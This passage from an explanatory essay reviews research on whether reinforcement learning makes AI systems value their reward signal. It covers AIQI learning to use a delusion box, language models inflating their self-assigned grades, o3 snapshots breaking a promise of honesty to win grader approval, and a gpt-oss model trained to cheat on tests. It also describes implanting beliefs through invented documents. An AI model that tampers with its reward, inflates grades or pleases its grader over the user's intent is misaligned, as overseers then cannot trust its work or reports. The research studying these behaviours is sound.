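Turner argues that when developers keep the networks that collect the most reward, they select for pursuing anything that goes along with reward as strongly as for pursuing reward itself. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selection favours agents that seek red objects just as strongly as agents that seek reward. Similarly, few people make passing on their genes their main aim, even though evolution selected for it.

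That answer shows that training need not produce reward-seekers, but it doesn't show that they are unlikely. When several motives earn the same reward, the outcome depends on which of them the network already has and how easily training strengthens each one.

Turner agrees that AIXI would wirehead, but does not consider it the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement learning. This is the main point in dispute, and Turner's position is weakest for agents that search for reward while they run. The AIXIjs agents simulate futures and add up the predicted rewards, so they value reward by construction. Turner suggests that the share of an agent's computation that comes from such a search is probably the key factor. An agent that reasons well could also discover tampering without stumbling on it. It could infer the possibility from how computers work or, as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume,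 form and test hypotheses about its reward.

Language models weaken Turner's case in another way. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then often train it further by reinforcement learning. The text includes discussions of tests, grading and machine learning, so the model can produce thoughts about its grader before it gets its first reward. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that the original essay had missed this, and that training might reinforce such thoughts. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

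### Is planning essential?

The methods Turner discusses are model-free, meaning they adjust behaviour without building an explicit model of the environment. A network trained this way may still learn to plan. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained model-free agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape where they had to find food and survive. The agents learned to remember food patches by several features and to plan ahead implicitly, although the training method did not require it.

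Some universal agents don't search through possible futures at all. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues defined in 2023, predicts its own later actions instead of searching for the best ones, but it keeps a model of the environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, dispensed with the model too. Their agent, AIQI, works as follows:

1. It records the return that followed some of its past actions. The return is the total reward over the next *H* steps, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and rounded down to a multiple of 1/*M*.
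2. It can't know an action's return until *H* steps have passed, so it enters returns in the record only at every *N*th step, where *N* is at least *H*.
3. It considers many possible rules for predicting returns and shifts its belief towards those that fit the record, much as AIXI does with programs.
4. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

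If ψ(*z* | *ha*) is the probability it gives to a return of *z* after action *a*, the prediction it maximises is

$$\hat Q(h,a) = \sum_{z} z\,\psi(z \mid ha)$$

Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, the value of AIQI's behaviour eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible value, with probability 1. The proof requires that one of the prediction rules correctly describes the returns AIQI will get. Those returns depend on the predictions, so the requirement is circular, but a reflective oracle can satisfy it.

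The theorem implies that AIQI will learn to use a delusion box on most steps if the box raises its reward enough. Suppose the robot averages a reward of 0.4 by honest cleaning and 1 with the box. To stay within 0.05 of the best possible value, it has to use the box on more than nine steps out of ten. AIQI learns this without any concept of a box. A random action sets the reward to 1, high returns follow, and the rules that predict those returns gain weight. A dogmatic prior could keep AIXI away from the box forever, but AIQI's random actions do not depend on what it expects from them.

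Kim and Lee's result shows that an agent can find the box without planning, through persistent trial and error, as the Q-learning agent that settled on a corrupt square also did. But AIQI still meets the condition about valuing the signal, because by definition it picks the action with the highest predicted return. It also keeps trying every action for as long as it runs, which Turner says no sensible real agent would do, so the result doesn't answer Turner's objection about exploration.

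### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting let language models set their own reward, which gave them an easy way to tamper. They used REINFORCE to train two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The tasks were to say whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news article in one sentence. A program scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference summary.

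Africa and Ting trained each model under three conditions. In the "control" condition, the reward was the true score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the model's control over its reward.

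On summaries, the selfgrade version of Llama soon received a reward of about 0.95, while its true score was about 0.05. The control version scored about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score:

| Task and condition | Grade inflation |
|---|---|
| Summaries, selfgrade | about 0.92 |
| Summaries, honest | about 0.55 |
| Film reviews, selfgrade | about 0.20 |
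| Film reviews, honest | near zero or negative |

More than half of the inflation on summaries was ordinary overconfidence, which appeared even when the grade had no effect. Control of the reward added about 0.37 to the inflation. Inflation was lower where right and wrong answers were easy to tell apart. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can tamper with its reward and keep doing its task.

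These results fit the lemma that Africa and Ting proved for ideal agents, but they don't show that the models valued reward. The REINFORCE formula alone would produce the same results. A language model gives itself high marks some of the time, each high mark brings a high reward, and the formula makes high marks more likely. Good and bad answers earned almost the same reward, so nothing kept the quality of the answers up.

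Models often give themselves high marks before any such training. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) asked a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, to grade its own answers from 0 to 9 before it had been trained this way. Of the 71 replies that named a single number, 42 gave a 9. Turner's robot never pressed the button, but these models give themselves high marks from the start. Africa and Ting's experiment is therefore mainly relevant to the condition that the agent has found out it can alter its signal, which the experiment meets by design.

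Zhong then trained the model on the rewards it chose for itself, in 60 runs that differed only in their random seed and in which of two questions Zhong used to ask for the reward. An ideal reward-seeker would have behaved the same way in every run, but Zhong's models ended up very different from one another. Some claimed to have feelings, some produced strings of hyphenated words, and one praised its own answers as complete and worth full marks. Zhong rewarded the model for naming a valid number, whatever its size, so this training encouraged grade inflation less than Africa and Ting's did.

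### Does a model follow its grader?

High scores aren't enough to tell whether a model values reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, which means earning high reward by actions the designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, which means working out what would earn high reward and acting on it. A well-known program trained on a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going round in circles collecting points, but it had no concept of reward to seek. A language model could seek reward without hacking it, for example by refraining from cheating on a coding task only because it expects the grader to notice.

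A reward-seeker of the second type looks like a well-behaved model as long as its grader and its developers want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their method has four steps:

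1. They have a language model write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which describe a world where the grader rewards one style of code and another authority wants the opposite style.
2. They train one copy of the model to predict these documents, which makes it treat the claims in them as facts.
3. They train a second copy on documents in which the two authorities have swapped preferences.
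4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses style *f*, *G* is the grader and *D* the other authority, the result is the gap

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(G \text{ wants } f,\ D \text{ does not}) - \operatorname{logit} R(D \text{ wants } f,\ G \text{ does not})$$

where logit *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm matters when a style is already very common or very rare, because its rate then has little room to change.

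The documents have to describe two authorities that want different things, because models infer one authority's preferences from the other's. In an early trial, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about a fictional EU law on coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and followed it. They later used conflicting authorities to test three models, each trained to please a known authority. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the correct authority every time.

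They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The odds ratio in the table is how many times greater the odds of breaking the promise were when the model believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

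| Snapshot | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 70 |

Across 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and other authorities also tended to grow during training, while gaps between non-grader authorities changed little. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

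This is good evidence that the o3 snapshots represented their grader, since their behaviour depended on facts about it. Højmark and colleagues also cite findings by the AI developer Anthropic about the internals of its own models. Its researchers found internal signals in Claude Fable 5 that distinguished tasks where cheating was easier. When they suppressed the model's representation of its grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

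The evidence that the snapshots valued the grader's approval is more ambiguous. The late snapshot broke its promise in order to get that approval, which is close to Turner's test of preferring reward to the intended task. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. A model that seeks approval only as a means would stop once the grader could no longer affect it, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent always seeks its reward.

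The study doesn't test whether a model would alter its signal. The documents changed what the grader liked, and the model responded by pleasing the grader, which an agent with a delusion box doesn't need to do. In Cohen's terms, the snapshots may have aimed at the grader's verdict, which corresponds to the number on the magic box. An agent with that aim would gain nothing by putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera.

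The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what made o3 more responsive to its grader.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

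Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further training, because working out what the grader wants is useful in almost any task. An equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, makes this kind of argument more exact. Suppose a model gives response *i* with probability $p_i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the response shows some trait, such as thinking about the grader, and 0 if it doesn't. Training multiplies each probability by a factor $w_i$, scaled so that the average factor is 1. The share of responses with the trait then changes by

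$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i p_i w_i z_i - \sum_i p_i z_i = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$$

which is the covariance between the trait and the factor. If 1% of responses show the trait and training multiplies their probability by 1.5 on average, the share rises to 1.5%. If no response shows it, the covariance is 0 and the share stays at 0. This is Turner's point about the robot that never pressed the button.

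The equation also allows a trait to spread even if it earns no reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple table of action probabilities with GRPO, which reinforces the better of several attempts at the same prompt. The reward depended only on the quality of each action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer. In the same way, thoughts about the grader could spread because careful answers happen to contain them.

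Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on several models and training pipelines. The forum post *Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a toy mathematical model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training includes *N* kinds of task. In each, the model can use a habit that works only for that task, which it does with probability *q* at first, or it can ask itself what the grader rewards, which it does with probability *p*. Both earn full reward. Under policy-gradient training, the push that a strategy gets is proportional to how often the model uses it. Each habit gets its push from one kind of task, but reward-seeking gets a push from all *N*.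 Reward-seeking therefore comes to dominate if

$$N p > q$$

If the model starts by using the right habit 10% of the time and thinking about the grader 0.1% of the time, reward-seeking takes over once there are more than 100 kinds of task. If thoughts about the grader are ten times rarer, the threshold rises to 1,000. The boundary is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the boundary in the *Physics of RL* toy model is roughly straight on such a graph too. Turner allowed for this effect in a 2022 essay, noting that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward from many tasks at once.

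The calculation concerns whether a trained network comes to value its reward signal, and it leaves out the possibility of altering that signal. It also applies to any strategy that is useful in every kind of task, including doing what the user intends. That strategy earns as much as reward-seeking when the grader is accurate, so varied training strengthens both. Grading errors favour reward-seeking. If the grader misjudges 2% of tasks in a way the model can predict, a model that follows the grader earns full reward on those tasks, more than a model that does what the user wanted.
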